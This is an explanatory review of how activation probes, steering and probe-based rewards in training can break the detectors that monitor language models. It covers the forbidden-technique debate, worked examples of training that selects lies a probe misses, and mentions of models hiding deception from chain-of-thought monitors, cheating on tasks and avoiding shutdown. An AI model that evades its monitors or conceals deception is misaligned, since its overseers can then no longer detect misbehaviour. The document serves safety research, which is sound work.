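# How strongly different uses of activation signals in training push on the detectors that read them

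## Activations, probes and what it means for a detector to stay valid

A large language model turns one text into another through a long series of calculations. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations, and they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Researchers have built simple classifiers that read activations to detect false statements, deceptive answers or harmful requests, and developers can use these classifiers to monitor a model while it is in use. Developers can also use the readings in training, for example by training a model to lower a measurement of its dishonesty. But this may lower the measurement without reducing the dishonesty, in which case the developer has lost a monitor and gained nothing. How likely that is depends on how the readings are used in training.

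### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector per token, a fixed-length list of numbers called an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied models whose activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. A prompt or an answer has many tokens, so researchers usually reduce it to one vector h by averaging the activations over tokens or taking the last token's activation.

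A probe is a small classifier that takes h as its input. The linear kind has one weight for every entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a single offset b. Its raw score is

s = w·h + b

which means: multiply each entry of h by its weight, add up the products, add b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−s), then squeezes the raw score into the range from 0 to 1, so that it reads as an estimated probability. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5.

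The weights come from labelled examples. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Google's small open model Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic online comments, then used a separate text classifier to label each reply as toxic or not. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and rescaled every entry to the same mean and spread. Using logistic regression on 500 replies, they found the w and b whose predicted probabilities best matched the labels. They repeated this at every layer, kept the layer where the probe separated the two groups best, and used another 50 replies to choose a threshold, the score above which a reply is classed as toxic.

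The score depends only on the part of h along w, so an activation can move a long way in any perpendicular direction without changing the score. Fitting the probe finds whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be the property the developer had in mind. A detector can therefore be poor before any further training starts. For example, Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts that merely sounded harmful.

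A steering vector is in the same space as w, but it is used to change activations rather than read them. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, build one for an "evil" persona by running a model on two sets of responses, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. They average the activations over each set and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. Replacing the activation h with h + εv at one layer strengthens the trait if ε is positive and weakens it if ε is negative. Methods for building steering vectors differ mostly in how many contrasting examples they use, from a single pair of prompts to the mean difference over many pairs (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) also gives a subtractive form, h − d(d·h), which removes the part of the activation along a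 unit-length direction d and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How training changes a model

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. In ordinary language modelling, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each of the model's weights, and each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these slopes by working backwards from the loss through the layers. It also computes the slope with respect to each activation, which shows the direction in which a training example pushes h.

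In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on chosen example texts, and each step makes the tokens in those texts more probable. Often the developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. The algorithm needs only the reward values, so the scoring rule can compute them by any method, including one that isn't differentiable.

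Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. A person, a text classifier or a probe can choose the preferred answer.

### Four checks of validity

A detector is valid to the extent that its score tracks the property it is supposed to measure. Whether it stays valid after further training involves four questions, and a detector can do well on some and poorly on others.

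A monitor's threshold is calibrated, in the sense that matters to the person running it, if it still produces the error rates it was set for. For example, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts should still flag 1%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines this kind of calibration and distinguishes it from the calibration of probabilities, which concerns whether cases scored at 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time.

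One test of a detector is whether a frozen probe, which the developer fitted before training and left unchanged, still ranks cases correctly. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high even when a monitor that uses a fixed threshold has stopped working.

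Suppose a probe for dishonesty gives raw scores to five honest and five dishonest answers, with the threshold at 0, and training then lowers every score by 2.5.

| | Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Flagged at threshold 0 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3.0, −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, 0.5 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | 1 honest, 5 dishonest | 0.96 |
| After | −5.5, −4.5, −4.0, −3.5, −2.0 | −2.3, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 honest, 1 dishonest | 0.96 |

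Of the 25 possible pairs of a dishonest and an honest answer, the dishonest answer scores higher in 24, both before and after, so the AUC is 24/25 both times. But the monitor used to catch all five dishonest answers and now catches only one. Moving the threshold to −2.5 would restore its original performance exactly, but someone would first have to notice the drop.

In real models, a probe's threshold can fail even when the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Shire and Kim froze probes for harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped each model for a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of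 the 18 cases. Where Shire and Kim tried resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, the false alarm rate returned to its target without new labels, so this failure is easy to repair. It can also come from training that does use the detector. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that harmful and benign answers both shifted across a frozen probe's boundary while the two groups stayed separable.

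The AUC scale is also compressed near the top. If the scores of both groups form bell curves of equal width, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 then means that the gap between the groups has shrunk by about a fifth. A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change d, which explains the results in the table.

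A frozen probe's ranking gets worse when the direction along which the model separates the two groups changes. Under the same idealised assumptions, with round clouds of activations, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation after a rotation by an angle θ, which is 87% at 30 degrees. Tsatsos measured rotations of 30 to 35 degrees in models that had undergone distillation (fine-tuning on text from a stronger model). The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than cos θ would give, and their AUC on one prompt set changed by at most 0.011. A visible change in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a detector has failed, and finding out requires testing the detector on labelled cases.

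**Do held-out probes still rank cases correctly?** A held-out probe is one that the developer fitted separately and never used in training. Many different probes can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on separate sets of replies, and the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If training pushes an activation directly against one probe's weight vector, the score of a second probe with weights of the same length falls by about a quarter as much. So if training ruins the probe it used but the held-out probes still work, it has probably defeated only that probe. If the held-out probes fail too, the result is harder to interpret, because their weights are also frozen and ordinary changes in the model's activations can make them inaccurate.

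**Can a refitted probe recover the property?** The developer collects labelled activations from the trained model and fits a new probe from scratch. If the new probe works, the information is still present in a form that a linear probe can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both outcomes. In small models that continued training, old probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps, but a single map from the new activations back to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored their performance. This is representation drift, in which the model encodes the same information differently. A different training objective, which pulled activations towards their own reconstruction from a text description, removed content altogether, and new probes also performed badly.

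Passing this last check shows only that a working detector could exist, which is of little use to a developer who is still running the old one or who has no reliable labels for the trained model. It also doesn't show what the new probe is detecting. In one case from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a model trained against harmfulness probes answered a dangerous request with a harmless recipe, and a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in that answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to an alarming word.

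### Why every experiment needs an ordinary-training baseline

All four checks can fail even when no detector was used in training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes for four properties in two open models and then applied routine updates to the models. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters cut the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the type of adapter training. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, did so in 1% to 3% of cases. Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so most of the loss was drift.

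These figures are hard to reconcile with the nearly constant AUCs in Tsatsos and in Shire and Kim. The property being detected explains part of the difference. Tsatsos used a prompt set called XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probe was the steadiest of the four, with large drops in 8% of cases against 57% for the personal-data probe. This doesn't explain Shire and Kim's results, because some of their prompts came from the same collection as those for Duan's harmfulness probe, which was much less steady. But Duan read only the last token of each prompt and fitted probes on fewer than 700 examples, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and fitted on 3,200. Either difference might matter, and there is no standard rate of decay that could be subtracted from a detector's results.

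Each experiment has to measure the decay with its own control run, which uses the same starting model, data, algorithm and number of steps but leaves the detector out of training. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.85 in a run that penalises its score, and from 0.95 to 0.88 in the control run. The penalty then accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.10 drop. The algorithm has to match because some algorithms change the model more than others. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found the largest shifts in behaviour after supervised fine-tuning and much smaller ones after reinforcement learning, with matching shifts inside the model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) has a suitable control for steering, a model fine-tuned on the same trait data with the steering strength set to zero.

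In Wehner and Fritz's preference-training runs, which used one random seed, labels from the baseline, a text classifier, harmed held-out and refitted probes more than labels from a probe did. Without the classifier run, any harm in the probe run would have looked like a result of using a probe.

### The uses compared

Developers can bring activation readings into training in several ways:

- **Loss penalty:** the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, and the gradient passes through the probe (direct pressure).
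- **Reward or preference label:** the score decides which answers training reinforces, and no gradient passes through the probe (indirect pressure).
- **Adversarial perturbation:** the training procedure disturbs the activations so as to bring out bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well regardless.
- **Temporary steering:** the developer adds a steering vector, or removes a direction, during training only.
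- **Gradient masking:** the developer blocks or alters part of the gradient, either along a direction in activation space or for chosen weights.
- **Data selection:** activation readings decide which examples the model trains on.

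## The case for keeping detectors out of training

Some AI safety researchers would rule out all of these uses, at least for powerful models. They value a detector mainly as a test of what training has produced, and they expect it to stop working as a test once developers train on it.

### Optimising against a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that a developer who optimises against a detector of unaligned thoughts gets more aligned thoughts to some extent, but is also "partially optimizing for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Yudkowsky concludes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The revised edition from MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, keeps this passage unchanged (*AGI Ruin*, 2025).

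Training responds only to the detector's score. That score falls equally whether the model stops planning to deceive or makes the same plan in a form the detector misses. Which happens more often depends on which is easier for training to reach, and Yudkowsky's "partially" doesn't specify the proportions.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes the same process in terms of natural selection. Training against a detector removes the bad behaviours that the detector catches. Training for capabilities then produces new ones, and the next round removes those that the detector catches. After many rounds, the surviving behaviours are the ones it can't catch. This can happen without the model intending it or even having a concept of being watched.

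Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the argument into a rule. A model produces an output X by some method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. Developers may train on X, but never on M or T, because they need T to detect misbehaviour. If they do train on T, Mowshowitz warns, "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on".

Research on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, prompted the essay. In OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* (2025) and the research behind it, models trained against monitors sometimes kept the behaviour while the monitor stopped flagging it. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to frontier models' chains of thought. This is evidence about text, which a model can reword, so it supports a rule about activations only by analogy.

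Mowshowitz's rule also covers much more than penalties and rewards. Suppose a developer reads the transcripts that a monitor flagged and repairs the faulty training tasks that the model was exploiting. Training still rewards the model for exploiting the faults that the monitor missed. OpenAI raised this possibility, though it had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz thinks that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model adds some pressure, and that avoiding it completely is very hard. On that view, blocking the gradient through a detector reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

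Taken literally, this rule would leave a developer with nothing to do about a bad reading. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint just before the item on detectors in his list, that knowing one system is planning to kill us doesn't enable anyone to build a stronger system that isn't. But Mowshowitz also calls the optimisation pressure available from T "precious" and asks developers to use it wisely, which suggests he would allow a little of it.

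The argument also depends on how the model learns. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), calls the argument "100% right" and thinks that straightforwardly training language models on interpretability is almost certainly a very bad idea. Byrnes allows two exceptions. The first is interpretability thorough enough to catch every bad thought, which Byrnes considers a long shot. The second is a system that, unlike language models, is built like Byrnes's picture of the human brain, where beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. A detector could read the beliefs while its output trained only the desires, so no gradient would reshape the beliefs to evade it. In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if such a system happened on a form of deception that the detector missed, the reward would still teach the system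 to repeat it.

### What is left to check with

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objects that the argument would forbid nearly all training, because developers always optimise some proxy for good behaviour. Developers routinely penalise the lies that human raters notice, which also favours the lies that raters don't notice. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals, and calls the objection to internals an "isolated demand for rigor".

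A commenter on the post replied that the difference is what the developer can still check afterwards. A model trained only on behaviour may have learned to look good, but the developer can still compare its behaviour with its chain of thought. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting.

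The chain of thought can mislead too, if the developer has trained on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model may also leave its deception out of the chain of thought. In either case, the developer can compare the chain of thought with the activations, which come earlier in the process that produces the text.

Suppose the developer also trains on the activations, and the detector stops finding anything. Either the bad behaviour is gone or the activations now represent it in a way the detector misses. The developer can't tell which, because there is no deeper signal to check the activations against.

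Training against a detector can leave a developer with a larger share of deceptive models than using it only for testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and a detector that no one has trained against flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. A developer who tests every finished model and discards the flagged ones loses 22% of them, and 2.6% of the rest are deceptive. A second developer trains against the detector until every model passes. Suppose this makes half of the would-be deceptive models honest, while the other half stay deceptive but pass the detector. This developer keeps every model, but 10% of them are deceptive.

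So training can halve the amount of deception and still leave a developer worse off than testing would have. In this example, training gives a lower rate of deception than testing only if it makes more than about 87% of the would-be deceptive models honest. The second developer cannot measure that percentage without another detector.

Nanda answers that there probably is another detector. Interpretability has many tools, and they won't necessarily all break together. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Probes for other concepts may also survive. Nanda admits that all these tools might turn out to be fragile, but doesn't want the field to abandon a promising line of research because of an untested assumption.

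Nanda also doubts that the test is worth as much as its defenders suppose. Nanda does not trust any existing lie detector, and Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in the reports that accompany its models, in ways that Nanda considers experimental. This weakens the case for protecting today's detectors more than the case for training on them, because training can tolerate more errors. A reward can be wrong on many examples and still push a model in the right direction on average, whereas someone deciding whether to release a model has to trust a few readings of that one model.

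### The burden of proof

Even if some ways of training on internals are harmless, developers may not wait to find out which. The commenter who defended the held-out test predicted that laboratories will adopt any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes models to hide things. The commenter called this a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof" and gave the chain of thought as an example, saying that Anthropic at first simply optimised against it and that OpenAI had to publish a paper to make the case that doing so leads to concealment. A method that seemed to stop models from cheating on their tasks would be especially tempting, because developers would see the same result whether it had stopped the cheating or broken the detector.

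Nanda thinks the missing evidence would be easy to get. If Goodfire, a company that works on such methods, never checked for concealment, an outside researcher could, and Nanda would probably assign the project to a junior one. But Nanda thinks critics would have to show either that the method fails at its purpose and merely breaks the evaluations, or that the tools it breaks are important. Importance was easier to show for the chain of thought, which is clearly useful and which anyone can read. Nanda thinks researchers have so far shown an important use for internals only in probes that detect misuse.

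The two sides also disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda expects that making a frontier lab's training software use model internals would be so much trouble that no one will do it unless they expect a large gain. Another commenter estimated that it would take a few days' work at most. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be one of the easier cases.

Developers can also lose a held-out signal by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error gave Anthropic's reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and an earlier, separate error had exposed a much smaller share of episodes for one of those two.

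Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of containing none of them. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. These errors did limited damage because Anthropic wasn't relying heavily on the chain of thought for its safety case. A developer who plans to train on some detectors and reserve others would depend much more on keeping the two groups separate.

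### The dispute over Goodfire

In February 2026 the argument turned to Goodfire, which had just raised $150 million. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each training example and control what it does learn. Goodfire wants this to replace what it calls "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and try again.

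In *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one critic described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value lay in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. Another commenter in the debate defended guess-and-check as one of the better assurances that no one has optimised a model's internals to look good, because developers evaluate the model only after training it.

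*Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a question on the same forum, asked whether Goodfire's plan was a case of Mowshowitz's forbidden technique. Goodfire proposes to split each update into meaningful parts and choose among them, which differs from penalising a detector's score. One reply was that this would help only if people could identify and correctly interpret every part, and that since they can't, the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

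Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, accepted much of the concern. In the shortform thread, he said he would endorse such methods for a risky frontier training run only after someone had found a strong solution to the problem of training and testing with the same tools. He also thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers, since there are few of them, each would demand exclusive rights, and each could learn to do the work itself. But he would not promise never to sell to them, because Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or a training method that had met a high standard of evidence.

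The critic welcomed these answers and agreed that research on the size of the effects would be valuable. The remaining concerns were mostly about trust. The critic doubted that Goodfire would respond well to evidence of harm, because it was under commercial pressure and had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. The critic also couldn't see where investors expected profits to come from if not from frontier training. McGrath said that the agreements were no longer in the company's default paperwork, and confirmed Nanda's understanding that training on interpretability was just one of Goodfire's several directions.

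Goodfire itself calls the loss of an independent test a "real tension". It reports that a probe it used as a reward could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. As a general remedy, it suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with a different set.

### How different must the test be?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a similar rule, narrower than Mowshowitz's. It lets developers train on a measure of alignment, whether from behaviour, the chain of thought or the model's internals, but forbids them from then evaluating the model with that measure or a similar one. The rule meets Nanda's objection about proxies because it treats every proxy alike. It also preserves what the held-out argument was meant to protect, provided developers can tell when a test is dissimilar.

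Training against one detector can also ruin another, and two detectors can have the same blind spots from the start. Comparing their weights doesn't show whether they have either problem. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had quite different weights, but all ten learned from the labels of a single text classifier, so they could all miss a kind of toxicity that the classifier consistently missed. Detectors that work on different principles may also depend on the same information in the same layer.

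A reserved detector also becomes less reliable with use. If a developer changes the training setup each time the detector finds a problem, and stops when it finds none, the developer has used the detector to select the final setup. This selection is the indirect pressure that worries Mowshowitz. It is probably weak after a handful of such decisions, but it grows with each one.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different safeguard. Developers would keep a copy of the model from before any training on interpretability, run the evaluations on that copy, and trust the newer model no more than the old one. The later training puts no pressure on the copy's internals, but tests on the copy can't reveal a problem that arose later. For the trained model itself, developers need to know which detectors fail together. They can find this out directly by training against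 one detector and checking whether the others still catch cases where the right answer is already known.

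## The case for judging each use by how it pushes on the model

Researchers who reject a blanket ban mostly agree that training can ruin a detector, but they object that a ban treats very different procedures alike and gives up something valuable. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) says that current alignment methods all depend on someone defining what a good output is. It argues that training on interpretability is the most promising path, although some ways of doing it would destroy developers' ability to interpret the model. Nanda's examples of what may be easier to specify through internals are whether a model acted for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

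In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda separates loss penalties, which give the model "strong gradient signals on how to break" the tool, from probe rewards and from changes to the activations during training, such as temporary steering. Nanda treats any of these methods as a separate case when the developer regularly refits the tool, for example by retraining a probe every 100 steps. Refitting worries Nanda more than using a frozen probe because it may produce a model that no one can easily probe.

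Nanda also thinks the purpose of the training matters. Training a model to write code with fewer needless error-handling statements should do little harm to later audits, even if the developer uses a probe to do it, but training it to stop cheating on its tasks might make deception in general harder to detect.

### Direct and indirect pressure

The difference between a probe in the loss and a probe in the reward comes from the formula behind reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with weights θ gives the answer y with probability π(y), and the answer earns a reward R(y). Training tries to raise the expected reward:

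J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers, which no one can list, so the algorithm has to estimate the slope of J from a sample. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the slope becomes an average, E, over answers that the model itself produces:

∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main reinforcement learning algorithms for language models back to this formula. For each sampled answer, the algorithm works out which weight changes would make the answer's tokens more likely and multiplies those changes by the reward. In practice, it first subtracts a typical reward from each one, so that answers with below-average rewards become less likely. The algorithm uses the reward only as a number and never computes how it would change if the weights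 did.

Now let the reward include a probe, so that R(y) = T(y) − λs(y), where T is the reward for the task, s is the probe's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the probe reads the model in training, s depends on the weights as well as on the answer, and the formula above is incomplete. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the exact slope for this situation, which has a second term:

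∇J = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ] − λ E[ ∇s(y) ]

For a linear probe, s = w·h + b, so ∇s(y) shows how changing each of the model's weights moves the activation h along the probe's direction w. This term puts direct pressure on the detector because it gives the weight changes that would lower the score of a fixed answer y. Reinforcement learning with a probe reward omits this term and keeps only the other one, which puts indirect pressure on the detector by letting the score affect which answers become more likely.

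By contrast, when supervised fine-tuning uses a loss penalty, the developer has already chosen the texts, so there are no answers to select among. The probe affects the update only through the gradient term λ∇s.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Goodfire's claims about hallucinations, runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's answers. The copy's weights never change, so s depends only on the text and the second term is exactly zero. The trained model's activations can then affect the reward only by changing what the model writes.

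Shen and colleagues point out that DPO replaces the expected reward with a different objective, so it needs a separate argument. A probe that labels the preference pairs determines only which answer counts as preferred, so the pressure is still indirect. Wehner and Fritz tested both direct pressure, through supervised fine-tuning against a probe, and indirect pressure, through preference training with one.

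### Does leaving out the gradient help?

*No, detached linear probes won't save us* argues that researchers have oversold this distinction. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise things that have no usable gradient, and it works. If a model sometimes lies in a way that the probe misses, training will reinforce those lies, only more slowly. The slower pace can even hurt, since it gives the model more time to explore while it is still lying. Even if a probe were unrealistically good and missed a lie in only 1 of every 10,000 answers, a training run that samples a million answers would contain about a hundred missed lies.

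In an invented example, a model can answer a question honestly, tell a plain lie or tell a vaguely worded lie. Users prefer the lies, and the probe misses the vague ones. The total reward is the task reward minus the probe's score.

| Answer | Share of answers | Task reward | Probe score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Plain lie | 39% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
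| Vague lie | 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The average total reward is 0.288. In the simplest possible model, with one adjustable number per answer, each update is proportional to the answer's share times the gap between its reward and the average. The updates are +0.067 for the honest answer, −0.073 for the plain lie and +0.006 for the vague lie. At first, training mainly replaces plain lies with honest answers. But once plain lies are rare, the honest answer has a reward below the average and the vague lie has one above it, so the vague lie gradually takes over. The probe would still give each of the three texts the same score as before, but it has become useless because the model now tells only vague lies, which the probe misses.

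A commenter on the post replied that this still differs from a loss penalty. If someone rotates all of a model's activations and adjusts the layers that read them to compensate, the model writes exactly the same text, but a frozen probe now reads the wrong direction. A loss penalty pushes towards changes like this, since they lower the score without affecting the model's answers. A reward doesn't, because all the answers in a batch come from the same weights, and the differences in their rewards reflect differences between the answers.

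Both sides are partly right. Given enough samples, indirect pressure can select any evasion that shows up in the text, but it doesn't push the model to encode the same answer differently. The encoding may still change as a side effect, because any update that changes the text also changes the weights that produce the activations. How much it changes has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

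### Beliefs and desires

Byrnes's exception for brain-like systems depends instead on which parts of a system the detector's signal can change. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they learn that a friend whom they can't see or hear is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to something inside a person's learned model of the world, which would mean that evolution has already built a system that trains on its own internals.

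In this system, reward trains only people's desires, while predictive accuracy trains their beliefs, so people don't simply learn to believe that their friends are always fine. In Byrnes's simplified picture, desires are a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. If b stands for the thought, which a detector would read, and u for the desires, the score is u·b, and the reward changes u but not b.

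Language models have no such separation, which Byrnes considers a very large difference from brains. The weights that compute the activations also determine the next token, and a reward can update all of them, so even indirect pressure can change what the detector reads.

In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes writes that the reward will reinforce a deceptive plan the detector misses if the system happens to carry it out, though it won't create the plan or directly alter beliefs to favour it. The vague lie in the example above spreads this way. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn some reward and lead the system towards one that avoids it more fully. Keeping beliefs and desires separate protects the meaning of the detector's readings, but it doesn't stop training from selecting what the detector misses.

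Desires can also affect beliefs indirectly. For example, someone who finds a friend's troubles painful can avoid asking about them. Byrnes accepts that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than in theory, and calls his proposal a research direction that may not work. To apply it to language models, developers would need to find or create weights that encode desires but not beliefs, and update only those weights.

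The frozen copy used by Prasad and colleagues partly achieves this separation, since training can't change the network that the probe reads. But the probe then measures how the old model responds to a text, which may differ from what the new model computed when writing it. If the trained model develops a new deceptive plan and describes it in innocent words, the copy's activations may contain no sign of it.

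### The easiest way out

Nanda argues that gradient descent usually finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. If breaking the detector is the only way to do well on a task, the detector has to withstand everything that training can do to it. If the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, evasion only has to be harder to learn than good behaviour, which is a much lower standard. Nanda therefore expects the best results from methods that influence how a model generalises when several kinds of behaviour would fit the training data equally well.

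If the honest answer in the table earned a task reward of 1.0, its total would be 0.9, the same as the vague lie's. Both would become more common at the expense of the plain lie, but the honest answer starts out sixty times as common as the vague lie and would increase its lead. This would happen with the same probe and the same blind spot.

Goodfire calls the same principle "not fighting backprop". In its example, a model trains on texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many labelled directions, to estimate how far the gradient pushed on each direction. Training on the texts taught the model arithmetic and pirate speech, along with habits such as starting sentences with "So". A developer might try to keep only the arithmetic by deleting the pirate directions from the gradient. Goodfire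 reports that this fails because training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says some algorithms avoid this problem, but its essay doesn't explain how they work.

In their hallucination experiment, Prasad and colleagues asked the model to reconsider claims that a monitoring probe had flagged, and rewarded it for retracting or correcting them well. They had to block several shortcuts. They expected retractions to be easier to learn, so they held the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. They also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so that the model would get little reward for nonsense that the probe scored well.

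They conclude that learning the behaviour was easier in this case than evading the probe, and say that further optimisation might change this. But they infer which was easier from the training result. To use the principle in advance, a developer would need another way to measure how hard evasion is, and neither Nanda nor Goodfire offers one.

Part of that difficulty is the damage that evasion would do to the model's own thinking. Another argument in the debate is that developers should weigh how far a model can disguise a feature without such damage against how strongly training favours the behaviour that the feature supports. Avoiding shutdown is a hard case because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so many tasks could encourage it. If the detector is a linear probe, a small change in the activations may be enough to hide the behaviour. Developers have better prospects with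 a bad habit that the model doesn't need, if they catch it early with a detector that reads something the model's later reasoning depends on. On this view, developers should be able to explain beforehand why the features they measure will withstand training better than the misbehaviour will. This standard is demanding because, for most detectors, no one knows how much the model relies on the features they read.

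The pressure to misbehave can also change over time. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow training on interpretability only if no capability training accompanies or follows it, since capability training could bring the bad behaviour back in a form the detector misses. This condition would rule out most probe rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model usually learns the task and the restraint together.

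### Where the criteria disagree

If a developer fine-tunes a model on polite replies while penalising the score of a toxicity probe, the probe could stop working even though the model learns to be polite. Nanda's principle suggests that the penalty is fairly safe, because politeness is easy to learn from these texts and the model has little reason to hide any toxicity. But the penalty pushes directly on the activations, and it continues after the model becomes polite. The raw score of a linear probe has no lower limit, so each step can push the activations further in the same direction. If the developer penalises the sigmoid of the score instead, the push fades as the sigmoid approaches zero. With a reward, the push fades once all the sampled answers get similar scores.

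The opposite case is a probe reward on a programming task that the model can't solve honestly. Every honest attempt fails, so the only well-rewarded answers are cheats that the probe misses. Both Nanda's principle and Byrnes's correction predict evasion here, even though no gradient passes through the probe.

This second kind of failure might also spread to more detectors. One commenter on Nanda's post guessed that a probe reward is worse than a penalty because backpropagating through one probe will most likely defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning will find evasions that also work against others. This is plausible when the evasion is in the text, because every probe then has to classify the same innocent-looking answer.

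A reply pointed out that developers have long trained on something similar. A reward model, which predicts human ratings, is often a language model with a linear layer on its final activations, and using one doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. This is only modestly reassuring, because a reward model is usually a separate network and so is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model being trained.

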